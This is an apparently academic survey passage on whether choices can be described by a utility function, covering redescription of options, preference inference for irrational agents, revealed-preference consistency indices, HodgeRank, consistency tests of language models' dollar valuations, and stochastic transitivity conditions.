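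The utility function still has to rank "tea when the alternative is coffee" against "tea when the alternative is milk". But nobody can offer the agent that choice, because the first option requires the alternative to be coffee and the second requires it to be milk. The observer can therefore rank the two in whatever order makes the function fit the agent's actual choices, and no behaviour could show that ranking to be wrong.

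### Which distinctions are legitimate

Some redescriptions are obviously sensible. Sen gives another example of a polite guest, similar to the one who avoids the largest apple. This guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl, but takes nothing when only one is left, because taking the last one would be rude. If x is taking nothing, and y and z are taking each of the two apples, he chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}, which violates the Chernoff condition. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that one cannot determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. An observer who saw only these two choices could not tell whether the guest was polite or confused.

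A common reply, which also worked for Amartya's slices of cake, is that taking the last apple and taking an apple when another is left are different options. This is true, but it supports Sen, because one has to know about table manners to decide that the description should include the number of apples left and not the colour of the bowl.

In a 1957 example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, the menu matters for a different reason. A diner orders chicken when the restaurant offers chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frogs' legs. He takes the frogs' legs as a sign that the cook is skilled, and he wants steak only from a skilled cook. So the added detail should be the quality of the steak he expects, and any other sign of a good kitchen ought to have the same effect. Adding only whether frogs' legs are on the menu would fit the same two choices but miss this prediction.

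The philosopher John Broome proposed a general rule in *Weighing Goods* (1991). We may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it reasonable to prefer one to the other. Take the traveller who chose Rome over the mountains, home over Rome and the mountains over home. He may say that staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly, while staying at home after turning down Rome is not. His preferences then form a ranking without a cycle:

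home (instead of Rome) > Rome > mountains > home (instead of the mountains).

If cowardice is a good reason to prefer one way of staying at home to the other, Broome's rule permits the distinction and the traveller is consistent. If it is not, he ought to be indifferent between the two, and his preferences form a cycle.

Broome used this argument against moderate Humeans, who hold that reason can criticise a set of preferences for incoherence but can never criticise a single preference. If every preference is acceptable, so is every distinction between outcomes, and transitivity rules out no one's preferences. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović starts from the same worry and criticises attempts to protect the requirements of rationality from counterexamples by describing outcomes in more detail.

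*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* replies that Broome's argument does not refute moderate Humeanism. Standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already captures everything relevant to the agent, and it does not determine which descriptions are legitimate. On this view, that depends on the traveller. The longer description is right if he really thinks of the two ways of staying at home as different, but not if he thought up the difference only when someone pointed out his cycle. An observer can ask him, but would then be relying on more than the traveller's choices.

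Even a distinction between outcomes that everyone finds reasonable can conflict with another principle of rational choice. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one indivisible treat and doesn't mind which of her two children gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. This violates independence, which implies that a lottery between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as each of them. The violation disappears if "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat". *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes* contains an objection to the mother's preferences. Consequentialists hold that choices should depend only on what the agent values and on what lies ahead. Her preferences violate one of these two assumptions, because the fairness of the toss is in the past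 once the coin has landed.

Broome's rule is about which agents are rational. Someone who wants to describe an agent may prefer a different test, on which a redescription has to pay for its added detail by predicting more. Consider a dog that eats only when it is hungry. Described as a choice between food and its bed, its behaviour is inconsistent, since it takes the food on some days and not on others. "Food when hungry" and "food when full" remove the inconsistency, but everything depends on how the observer decides when the dog is hungry. Suppose he watches it on 20 days, each time with a different number of hours since its last meal. There are 2²⁰ possible records, a little over a million. If he claims that the dog eats whenever the gap is longer than some fixed number of hours, he allows only 21 of them, one for each place where the threshold could fall. If he calls the dog hungry on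 exactly those days when it ate, he allows them all, and he has only repeated the trivial construction in more natural words. (How the bodily state of real animals changes what they value is a subject for a later section.)

We can judge whether the added detail is justified by the standard of Dennett's real patterns, on which a good description is shorter than a list of the data. Suppose the dog chooses between every two of ten foods, once when it is hungry and once when it is full, which makes 90 choices. A ranking of ten foods takes about 22 bits. If the full dog departs from the hungry dog's ranking in a single choice, identifying that choice takes 6.5 bits, so a second 22-bit ranking is wasteful. If the hungry dog's favourite food drops to last place when the dog is full, nine choices change. Listing these nine exceptions takes about 39 bits, so adding a second ranking is shorter.

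Broome's rule and the test of prediction can give different answers. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee in even-numbered minutes and coffee to tea in odd ones. He has no good reason for the difference, so under Broome's rule we can't include the minute in the description of his options. But if he does behave this way, only a description that includes the minute will predict his orders. Sen's guest draws a reasonable distinction, which Broome's rule allows, but an observer who has seen him at only one dinner has no evidence that it will predict what he does at the next. Prediction is the better test of whether a function accurately describes an agent, while Broome's rule is the one to use for judging whether the agent is making a mistake.

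### Goals and ways of pursuing them

So far the observer has attributed apparently inconsistent choices to a wrong description of the options. He could also keep the description and say that the agent pursues its goal badly. Psychologists explained the shopper who crosses town to save ten dollars on groceries but not on a computer in this way. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether her behaviour could ever establish that this explanation is right.

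Mindermann and Armstrong split an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function R represents what the agent wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, which is a rule that specifies an action for every situation. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent if p, applied to R, returns the policy that the agent actually follows. They assume that the observer knows this policy completely, so further observation would teach him nothing.

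Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that makes the pair compatible. The proof only needs the planner that returns this policy whatever the reward function is. So without assumptions about the planner, the agent's behaviour does not rule out any reward function. This ambiguity is worse than that from rescaling a utility function, which leaves the ranking unchanged. It also creates a practical problem for anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that, whatever such a helper does, there is some reward function for which the shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

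The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they construct three degenerate pairs that do very well by this measure:

- The indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. The shopper wants nothing, and she behaves as she does regardless.
- The greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else. The shopper wants exactly what she does and is perfectly rational. This is the trivial construction again.
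- The anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest reward, with the previous reward function multiplied by −1. The shopper wants to avoid exactly what she does, and fails every time.

All three degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each degenerate pair consists of that program and a few extra lines.

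A sensible pair probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how far the agent's behaviour departs from its goal in every situation. In one experiment that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of these people would have to include both the effect and how it differs between goods. It would also have to settle questions people disagree about. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked about Allais's gambles in 1974, their subjects gave different answers about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

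Mindermann and Armstrong call this part of the case a conjecture, because they can't prove that the sensible pair is longer without a formal definition of "sensible", and finding one would solve most of the problem. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and the sensible pair could be the shortest of all in a language designed to make it so. They exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as finding a maximum or changing a sign, have short programs.

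Another of their results does not depend on the conjecture. If we multiply the sensible pair's reward function by −1 and adjust the planner to start by reversing the sign, the new pair returns the same policy and is only a few lines longer. On this account, the shopper wants to waste her money and her afternoon, and is about as bad at this as we thought she was at saving them. Even if the sensible pair were the shortest of all, a preference for simplicity could hardly distinguish it from its opposite.

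People still attribute goals and errors to one another all the time, and they often agree on them. Mindermann and Armstrong infer from this that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions and leave the search for a minimal set to later work. Assumptions that would exclude the pairs above are easy to think of.

| Account of the shopper | Assumption that excludes it |
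|---|---|
| She wants nothing | If her goals were different, she would act differently |
| She wants exactly what she does | Her goals concern results, such as money and free time, and not her own acts |
| She wants to avoid exactly what she does | She serves her goals better than chance would |
| She wants to waste money and time | She serves her goals better than chance would |

These assumptions are uncontroversial for an ordinary shopper, but they still allow more than one account of her. She may care only about dollars and be misled by percentages, or she may also care about getting a bargain, in which case she made no mistake. On both accounts she has goals that concern results, responds to them and serves them fairly well. An observer can rule out the love of bargains by assuming that ten dollars are worth the same to her in both shops, but then he has assumed part of what he wanted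 to find out.

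## Measuring how far choices are from a single utility function

Once an observer has settled how to describe the options, he can measure how closely the best single utility function reproduces the choices. For the traveller, we counted the choices that the best ranking reproduces, which was two out of three. But a count gives a mistake between two nearly equal options the same weight as a choice of the worst option over the best. Economists can do better with purchases, because they can use prices to measure the size of each contradiction.

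### Afriat's theorem

If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, economists say that the basket she bought is revealed preferred to the other, and they infer that she likes it at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, they infer that she likes the one she bought more, because she could have bought the other and spent the change on something extra.

This reasoning assumes that she would always like more of something. Without an assumption of this kind, every record passes the test, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. A utility function that gives every basket the same number fits any record, since a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets may buy any of them.

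Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, works through a record of three purchases. If the goods are bread, cheese and fruit and she shops once a week, it looks like this:

| Week | Basket bought (bread, cheese, fruit) | Prices | Cost of basket 1 | Cost of basket 2 | Cost of basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 2 | $2, $1, $4 | **$11** | $8 | $15 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 1 | $2, $3, $1 | $7 | **$9** | $8 |
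| 3 | 1, 1, 3 | $2, $4, $3 | $12 | $13 | **$15** |

The amounts in bold are what she spent. In week 1 she paid $11 for basket 1 when basket 2 would have cost $8, so she prefers basket 1 to basket 2. In week 2 she paid $9 for basket 2 when basket 1 would have cost $7, so she prefers basket 2 to basket 1. Weeks 2 and 3 contradict each other in the same way. Her choices also form a cycle, because she prefers basket 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1.

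The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) excludes such records. A record satisfies GARP if it contains no chain of purchases in which each basket is revealed preferred to the next and the shopper bought the last basket when the first was strictly cheaper. Anyone who maximises a strictly increasing utility function satisfies GARP, because such a chain would imply u(A) > u(A), where A is the first basket.

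In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse. If a finite record satisfies GARP, there is a continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function on which every basket the shopper bought is at least as good as anything else she could have afforded when she bought it. So utility maximisation implies nothing about such a record beyond GARP.

His theorem also says how to find the function. Give each purchase t a level uₜ and a positive weight λₜ, so that for every two purchases s and t

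uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − amount spent at t).

A computer can find such numbers quickly, or establish that there are none, by linear programming. The utility of any basket x is then the smallest value, over all purchases t, of

uₜ + λₜ × (cost of x at the prices of t − amount spent at t).

Weeks 1 and 3 on their own satisfy GARP, because basket 3 was too expensive in week 1. With both weights equal to 1 and levels of 0 and 3, a basket's utility is the smaller of its cost at week 1's prices minus 11 and its cost at week 3's prices minus 12. Basket 1 gets 0 and basket 3 gets 3. Everything she could have bought for $11 in week 1 gets at most 0, and everything she could have bought for $15 in week 3 gets at most 3, so both times she chose a basket with the highest utility she could afford. It is implausible that she has this function in her head, and many other functions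 fit the two purchases equally well.

### Putting a number on the contradictions

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and real purchase records often fail it. Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index, now usually called the critical cost efficiency index. For a share e between 0 and 1, a basket counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent. Lowering e removes comparisons and the contradictions that depend on them. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which no contradiction remains.

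In week 2, basket 1 would have cost $7 of the $9 she spent, or 78 percent, and in week 1, basket 2 would have cost 73 percent of what she spent. The contradiction between baskets 1 and 2 therefore lasts until e falls below 78 percent, and the other contradictions have disappeared by then. Her index is 0.78, so making her choices consistent requires disregarding 22 percent of her budget.

If a person has an index of 0.95, some utility function ranks each of her purchases above every basket that was more than 5 percent cheaper. She may have missed a better basket at nearly the same price. One can read this as waste or as an inability to tell similar baskets apart, and Dziewulski and colleagues mention a model of the second kind.

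The Houtman-Maks index, from 1985, is the largest share of the purchases that are consistent with one another, measured by the number of purchases rather than the money spent. The example satisfies GARP once week 2 is removed, so its score is two thirds.

Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed the money pump index in 2011. They imagined a trader who exploits the contradictions. In week 1 the shopper chose basket 1 although basket 2 was $3 cheaper, so exchanging basket 2 for basket 1 is worth at least $3 to her at those prices. In week 2 the opposite exchange is worth at least $2. A trader who offers her both exchanges can collect $5, which is 25 percent of the $20 she spent in the two weeks. For a cycle of any length, the formula is

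money pump = (sum of these surpluses around the cycle) / (total spending in the cycle).

The cycle of weeks 2 and 3 gives 3/24, or 12.5 percent, and the cycle of all three weeks gives 7/35, or 20 percent. The index for the whole record is usually the mean over all cycles, which is 19 percent here.

That mean is hard to compute for longer records. With 25 purchases there are more than a trillion cycles of length ten, and Smeulders and colleagues proved in 2013 that the general problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast exact method. Researchers have usually looked only at short cycles. Kader instead estimates the mean from random samples of cycles, and finds that leaving out cycles of more than four purchases made little difference for 396 households with inconsistent supermarket records.

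Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester's swaps index, from 2015, can be calculated without prices. Any ranking of the options can be scored by counting, for each choice, the available options it places above the one the agent chose, and averaging these counts over all the choices. The index is the lowest average that any ranking achieves, and the ranking that achieves it is the nearest to the agent's behaviour. Suppose a regular at a café nearly always follows the order tea, coffee, cocoa, water. If she once chooses coffee from the full menu, that counts as one swap, and if she chooses water, it counts as three. The Houtman-Maks index would count one discarded choice in either case.

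When every menu has two options, the number of swaps is the number of choices that the ranking contradicts. The traveller then scores one third, but three rankings give this score, so the index does not always identify one nearest ranking. Three rankings also tie for best for the shopper if the three baskets are the only options, each needing two swaps over her three purchases.

| Index | A consistent record | The shopper |
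|---|---|---|
| Afriat's efficiency index | 1 | 0.78 |
| Houtman-Maks index | 1 | 0.67 |
| Money pump index, mean over cycles | 0 | 0.19 |
| Swaps index, among the three baskets | 0 | 0.67 |

These indices can rank people's consistency differently. Afriat's index depends only on the most severe contradiction, so a person with one contradictory pair among a hundred purchases can score as low as someone who contradicts herself every week. The mean money pump doesn't reflect the number of contradictions either, since it is the same for one cycle that costs 10 percent and for fifty cycles that cost 10 percent each. An index by Mark Dean and Daniel Martin reflects both the number and the size of the contradictions. It uses the set of comparisons with the smallest total dollar value that can be discarded to remove every contradiction. For the shopper, these comparisons are worth $3 out of $35.

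In practice, the choice of index may matter less than this suggests. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, computed four indices (all the above except the swaps index) for 1,055 people in two settings. Within each setting, the rank correlations between indices averaged 0.81.

### A high score on an easy test

A shopper can get a perfect score because her budgets made it impossible to contradict herself. Suppose two goods cost $1 and $2 in one week and $2 and $1 in the next, and she has $12 to spend in the first week and $30 in the second. Any basket that uses up the $30 would have cost at least $15 in the first week, more than the $12 she had, so she satisfies GARP whatever she buys.

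If she has $12 in both weeks, she can contradict herself only by spending less than a third of her money on the cheaper good both times. Someone who divides the money at random does this one time in nine and passes the test the other eight, so her passing it is poor evidence that she maximises anything.

In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring how demanding a consistency test is by simulating people who choose at random from the same budgets as the real subjects. If the simulated choosers also score well, a real subject's high score is weak evidence of consistent preferences. Subtracting their average score from the subject's score measures how much more consistent the subject is than random choosers facing the same budgets.

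Experimenters can also make the test demanding by design. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman gave members of a large Dutch household panel 25 decisions each. In each one, the participant divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that both were equally likely to be chosen. The computer drew the budget lines at random, so they often crossed. Afriat's index averaged 0.881, which means that budgets had to be reduced by about 12 percent on average to remove a participant's inconsistencies.

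Choi and his coauthors also found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. They suggested that the index measures how well people make decisions in general, which would explain why a score from an experiment predicts wealth.

Chen and colleagues tested this reading directly. They asked regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China to make 22 decisions of the same sort, and compared the results with the same people's purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months. Average scores were high in both settings, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. Both tests also looked demanding by Bronars's standard, since only 1.5 percent of random choosers scored above 0.9 in the experiment and 6.2 percent in the supermarket. But people's scores in the two settings were not correlated.

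This counts against a single general ability, though perhaps less than it seems. Even within the supermarket, scores from different years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19. If the supermarket score is that unstable, it could hardly correlate strongly with anything. Scores from different tasks in a second experiment, with 302 other customers, correlated better: 0.41 between decisions about risk and decisions about sharing money with a stranger, and 0.31 between risk and food. Consistency seems to carry over to some extent between similar tasks. (Whether a *utility function* carries over is a different question, which a later section takes up.)

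A stricter benchmark also shows a difference between the experiment and the supermarket. It keeps a person's budgets but reshuffles her own spending shares among them, and counts her as an approximate utility maximiser if fewer than 5 percent of the reshuffled records score higher than the real one. In the experiment 77 percent of people passed, compared with 23 percent in the supermarket, so an index of about 0.94 was good evidence of consistency in the experiment but weak evidence in the supermarket. However, a shopper who spends close to 60 percent of her money on meat every month might fail because reshuffling barely changes her record, even though she nearly maximises a simple utility function.

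### Splitting strengths of preference

When there are no prices, we can measure the size of contradictions using the strength of the agent's preferences. Suppose we know how much the agent prefers one option to the other in each pair, and call this number the margin. A cardinal utility function reproduces the margins if each margin equals the difference between the two options' utilities. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, introduced a method, now called HodgeRank, that splits any set of margins into a part that a utility function can reproduce and a part made up of preference cycles.

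The method fits utilities by least squares, minimizing the sum of the squared gaps between the actual margins and the utility differences. The remainder is the cyclic part. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to that of the original margins, and each part's share of the total can be calculated. If the agent has compared every pair and each comparison has equal weight, an option's utility is the sum of its margins over the others divided by the number of options.

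Suppose an agent prefers A to B by 4, B to C by 3 and A to C by 5. The margins around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If the margins came from a utility function, the sum would be 0, because each option's utility would be added once and subtracted once. The best-fitting utilities are 3 for A, −1/3 for B and −8/3 for C.

| Pair | Margin | Utility difference | Left over |
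|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | 3⅓ | ⅔ |
| B over C | 3 | 2⅓ | ⅔ |
| A over C | 5 | 5⅔ | −⅔ |

Spreading the loop sum of 2 evenly over the three pairs gives each pair a leftover of 2/3 that the utility function doesn't capture. The squares of these leftovers add up to 4/3, and the squared margins add up to 16 + 9 + 25 = 50, so the utility function captures about 97 percent of the sum of squared margins.

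If C now beats A by 2 and the other margins stay the same, the loop sum is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, which gives a leftover of 3 for each pair. The squared margins add up to 29 and the squared leftovers add up to 27, so the utility function captures 2/29 of the total, or about 7 percent. The best utilities are 2/3 for A and −1/3 for both B and C. With these utilities, the agent would be indifferent between B and C, although it actually prefers B by 3, and would prefer A to C, although it actually prefers C by 2.

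The share of squared margin that a utility function captures can differ greatly from the share of choices that a ranking gets right. The agent with margins of 4, 3 and 5 has a transitive ranking, and the missing 3 percent comes only from the sizes of the margins. When there is a cycle, the share captured depends heavily on how strong the preferences in the cycle are. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 1, and all three beat a fourth option D by 10. The cycle accounts for 3 of the 303 units of squared margin.

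| Margins | Choices the best ranking contradicts | Squared margins captured |
|---|---|---|
| A over B by 4, B over C by 3, A over C by 5 | 0 of 3 | 97% |
| A over B by 4, B over C by 3, C over A by 2 | 1 of 3 | 7% |
| A, B and C in a cycle of 1s, each over D by 10 | 1 of 6 | 99% |

In the last case, the function gives no information about the order of A, B and C, but it reliably ranks D relative to them. Jiang and colleagues describe the same pattern with food. People may have cyclic preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of them prefer anything in the luxurious group to anything in the other. A ranking of the six foods then accurately describes preferences between the groups but not within them.

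If the agent has compared only some of the pairs, checking every triangle can miss inconsistencies. Someone who has compared six options in a ring, each only with its two neighbours, might prefer each option to the next by 1. There are no triangles to check, but the loop sum is 6. The method separates inconsistency around long loops like this one from inconsistency within triangles. It is also easy to compute, whereas finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices is NP-hard in general.

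The result depends on how margins are measured. If an agent chooses A over B four times in five, the margin might be the difference between the two frequencies, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, or the logarithm of the 4 to 1 odds. Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 for A over B, 4 to 1 for B over C and 16 to 1 for A over C. The log odds add up exactly, since log 4 + log 4 = log 16, so there is no cyclic part on the logarithmic scale. With frequency differences, the loop sum is about 0.32 and the function captures 98 percent. Neither scale is inherently correct. The logarithmic scale comes from a particular model of random choice, and the next section covers such models.

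Jiang and colleagues developed the method mainly for combining the ratings of many people, such as film viewers. They note that one person who judges by several criteria, as the traveller does, can produce the same cycles, and that these cycles need not be errors.

### Dollar valuations from language models

Some software prompts a language model to estimate what a person would pay for different options, given a short description of her wishes, and then fits a utility function to the answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether any single function could reproduce such answers. They used six models and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. For each kind of good, they wrote three customer descriptions, such as one of a traveler whose main priority is a low fare.

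The models answered two types of question. The first describes an item without a price and asks for the most the customer would pay for it. The second describes two offers, each an item with a price, and asks how much the price of the second offer would have to change for the customer to be indifferent between them. Each model answered each of 300 questions 15 times, in separate conversations, and the analysis uses the average answer to each question.

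In a made-up example, a model answers that the customer would pay at most $150 for a plain hotel room and $400 for a good one. The plain room costs $100 and the good one $550, so she would gain 150 − 100 = $50 from the plain room and lose 550 − 400 = $150 on the good one. The good room must therefore become $200 cheaper before she is indifferent between them. If the model answers $120 when asked directly for this discount, its two types of answer differ by $80.

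Ford and colleagues measured disagreement in three ways:

- The best-fit error. They gave every item its own dollar value, chosen by least squares to match all the answers as closely as possible, and computed the typical gap that remained (the root mean square).
- The path test. The price change between offers A and B should equal the change from A to some offer M plus the change from M to B. This is the loop sum again, now in dollars.
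- The test across question types, as in the example of the two rooms.

The best-fit error below is a percentage of the average price of the offers. The last two columns give the share of comparisons in which the disagreement was too large, by the usual 95 percent standard, to be explained by variation between repeated answers.

| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Path test failed | Test across question types failed |
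|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 69% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 39% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 40% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55% | 88% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6% | 42% |

For every model, a joint test rejected the claim that one utility function per customer reproduces the average answers. But the number of failed tests is a poor guide to how far the answers are from such a function. Qwen failed least often but had the largest error for hotels, probably because its repeated answers varied more. That variation makes a given disagreement harder to distinguish from chance and also adds to the error.

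The results for hotels differ from those for the other goods partly because the hotel test was more demanding. Each fit for flights had 19 free values to match 38 average answers, and each fit for apartments had 21 to match 39. There were only three hotel rooms, so three values had to match 23 answers. A function with fewer free values can fit conflicting answers less closely, and Ford and colleagues warn against treating the three kinds of goods as a controlled comparison.

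Disagreements about dollar values seldom changed which offer ranked higher. Answers to the two question types clearly favoured opposite offers in 2 to 12.5 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, and the path test produced such reversals in at most 4 percent. But errors can build up over longer chains. In a small additional test with four paths, GPT-OSS's average discrepancy grew from 8 percent of the price with two steps to 36 percent with sixteen.

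All three measures assume that utility is linear in money, so that a dollar is worth the same to the customer whatever she has already spent. GARP does not. Suppose a customer buys ten bags of coffee at $2 each in a month when she is well off, and five bags at $1 each in a month when she is short of money. She satisfies GARP, because ten bags would have cost $10 in the poorer month and she spent only $5. But no utility function that is linear in money fits her choices, since buying ten bags implies that the extra five are worth at least $10 to her, and buying five implies that they are worth at most $5. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) builds a money pump index on a stricter condition of this kind, and she would be exploitable by that measure.

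So some of the models' apparent inconsistency could be a sensible response to a limited budget. This is most plausible for the hotels, where the offers cost $100, $550 or $1,000 a night and a customer might well value her last hundred dollars more than her first. It is less plausible for small differences in airfare. Ford and colleagues also did not ask people any of their questions, and people's stated valuations are also known to depend on wording, so the results do not establish that the models are less consistent than the customers they stand in for.

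Preferences can also change in strength while their order stays the same. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. They measured the strength of preference from the scores a model computes for each possible answer where they could, and otherwise estimated it from repeated choices. The rankings were transitive or very nearly so. But changing an option's position on the menu, or adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one already there, could change how strongly a model preferred one option to another. When a model is nearly indifferent between two options, such a change can reverse its choice. For other choices, an ordinal utility function can describe these models well even though no fixed set of cardinal values does.

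## Telling random error from structured inconsistency

One morning a café regular chooses tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea. She may have a stable ranking and have slipped once, or she may have used a different ranking for each choice. If she slipped, a utility function still describes what she prefers, and the cycle is noise. If she switches between rankings, an accurate description has to include each ranking and how often she uses it. A single cycle can't distinguish these explanations, but her choices over many mornings sometimes can.

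### One utility function with noise

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed that every option has a fixed utility, which chance raises or lowers a little on each occasion. The agent takes whichever option is higher at that moment. If the noise is normally distributed, independent between options and equally large for all of them, with standard deviation σ, then

P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (σ√2)),

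where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Two options with equal utilities each win half the time, and the better one wins more often as the gap between them widens. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's model, from 1952, uses a curve that is easier to calculate:

P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))).

In this model the logarithm of the odds equals u(A) − u(B), which is why odds of 4 to 1, 4 to 1 and 16 to 1 left no cyclic part on the logarithmic scale in the last section. If those are the regular's odds for tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and tea over cocoa, she makes these choices 80, 80 and 94 percent of the time. When she makes each choice once, with independent noise, she still produces a cycle in about one round out of 13. The cycle is equally likely to run in either direction, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.06 and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.94 are equal apart from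 rounding. So if her cycles keep running in the same direction, random error is probably not the only cause.

Both are random utility models, in which each choice maximises a utility that varies randomly from one occasion to the next. The utilities may vary in any way, so the definition covers an agent who switches between completely different rankings as well as one with fixed utilities plus noise.

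### Conditions on repeated choices

Three conditions help to tell these possibilities apart. They apply to any three options A, B and C, in whatever order one labels them.

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if the agent chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it chooses A over C at least half the time.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: under the same assumptions, it chooses A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of the other two choices.
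- The triangle inequality: P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) is at most 1.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that the weak condition is ordinary transitivity, where "prefers" means "chooses at least half the time". So for finitely many options, it holds exactly when some utility function matches all the majority choices.

The triangle inequality holds for every random utility model because whenever the agent's current ranking puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. If A is above B on 90 percent of occasions and B is above C on 90 percent, then both hold on at least 80 percent, so A is above C at least that often.

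A moderate condition requires the agent to choose A over C more often than it makes the less frequent of the other two choices (A over B and B over C), unless all three are equally frequent. The strong condition implies the moderate one, which implies both the weak condition and the triangle inequality. Neither the weak condition nor the triangle inequality implies the other.

Thurstone's model with equal noise and the Bradley-Terry model both satisfy the strong condition because their noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. The chance of choosing one option over another therefore depends only on the gap between their utilities. When A is above B and B is above C, the gap from A to C is at least as large as the gap from A to B or from B to C.

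This argument fails if some options are noisier than others. A customer might have average utilities of 2 for a cheese sandwich, 1 for a ham sandwich and 0 for soup. Her taste for sandwiches varies little (a standard deviation of 0.5), but her taste for soup varies a lot (a standard deviation of 3). She chooses cheese over ham 92 percent of the time and ham over soup 63 percent. She chooses cheese over soup only 74 percent of the time, although strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 92. Her choices still come from one set of average utilities plus noise.

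With normal noise, her choices still satisfy the moderate condition. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) presents a theorem by He and Natenzon that explains why. Choices satisfy this condition exactly when the chance of choosing one option over another increases with their utility difference divided by some distance between them. The distance from soup to either sandwich is large because soup is very noisy, so the same utility difference has less effect on her choices.

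If the noise also differs in shape, even weak stochastic transitivity can fail. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves that independent noise with the same distribution for every option guarantees this condition, and uses dice as a contrast. Suppose three-sided die A has the faces 2, 4 and 9, B has 1, 6 and 8, and C has 3, 5 and 7. All three average 5, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible rolls.

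The table compares five agents. The professors and the agent with a fixed cycle come up below.

| Agent | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café regular (Bradley-Terry) | 80% | 80% | 94% | yes | yes | yes |
| Customer with a variable taste for soup | 92% | 63% | 74% | yes | no | yes |
| Jim's professor | 67% | 67% | 33% | no | no | yes |
| Bob's professor | 90% | 90% | 70% | yes | no | no |
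| Agent with a fixed cycle | 100% | 100% | 0% | no | no | no |

According to *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), the strong condition lets a statistician estimate choice probabilities more and more accurately as the number of options grows, while the moderate and weak conditions do not. This gives researchers a practical reason to prefer the strong condition, but it is not evidence that a given agent satisfies it.

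### Three rankings that average to a cycle

The example of the two professors comes from *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011). Jim, a doctoral student, meets his professor three times a week, and each time he offers her a choice between two of three places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Jim begins to doubt that she is rational.

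Her explanation is that she teaches in a different building each day and picks whichever place is closer.

| Day | Her ranking by distance | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A | B | C |

Each of her choices maximises some ranking, yet her majority preferences across days form a cycle. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in elections, with voters in place of days.

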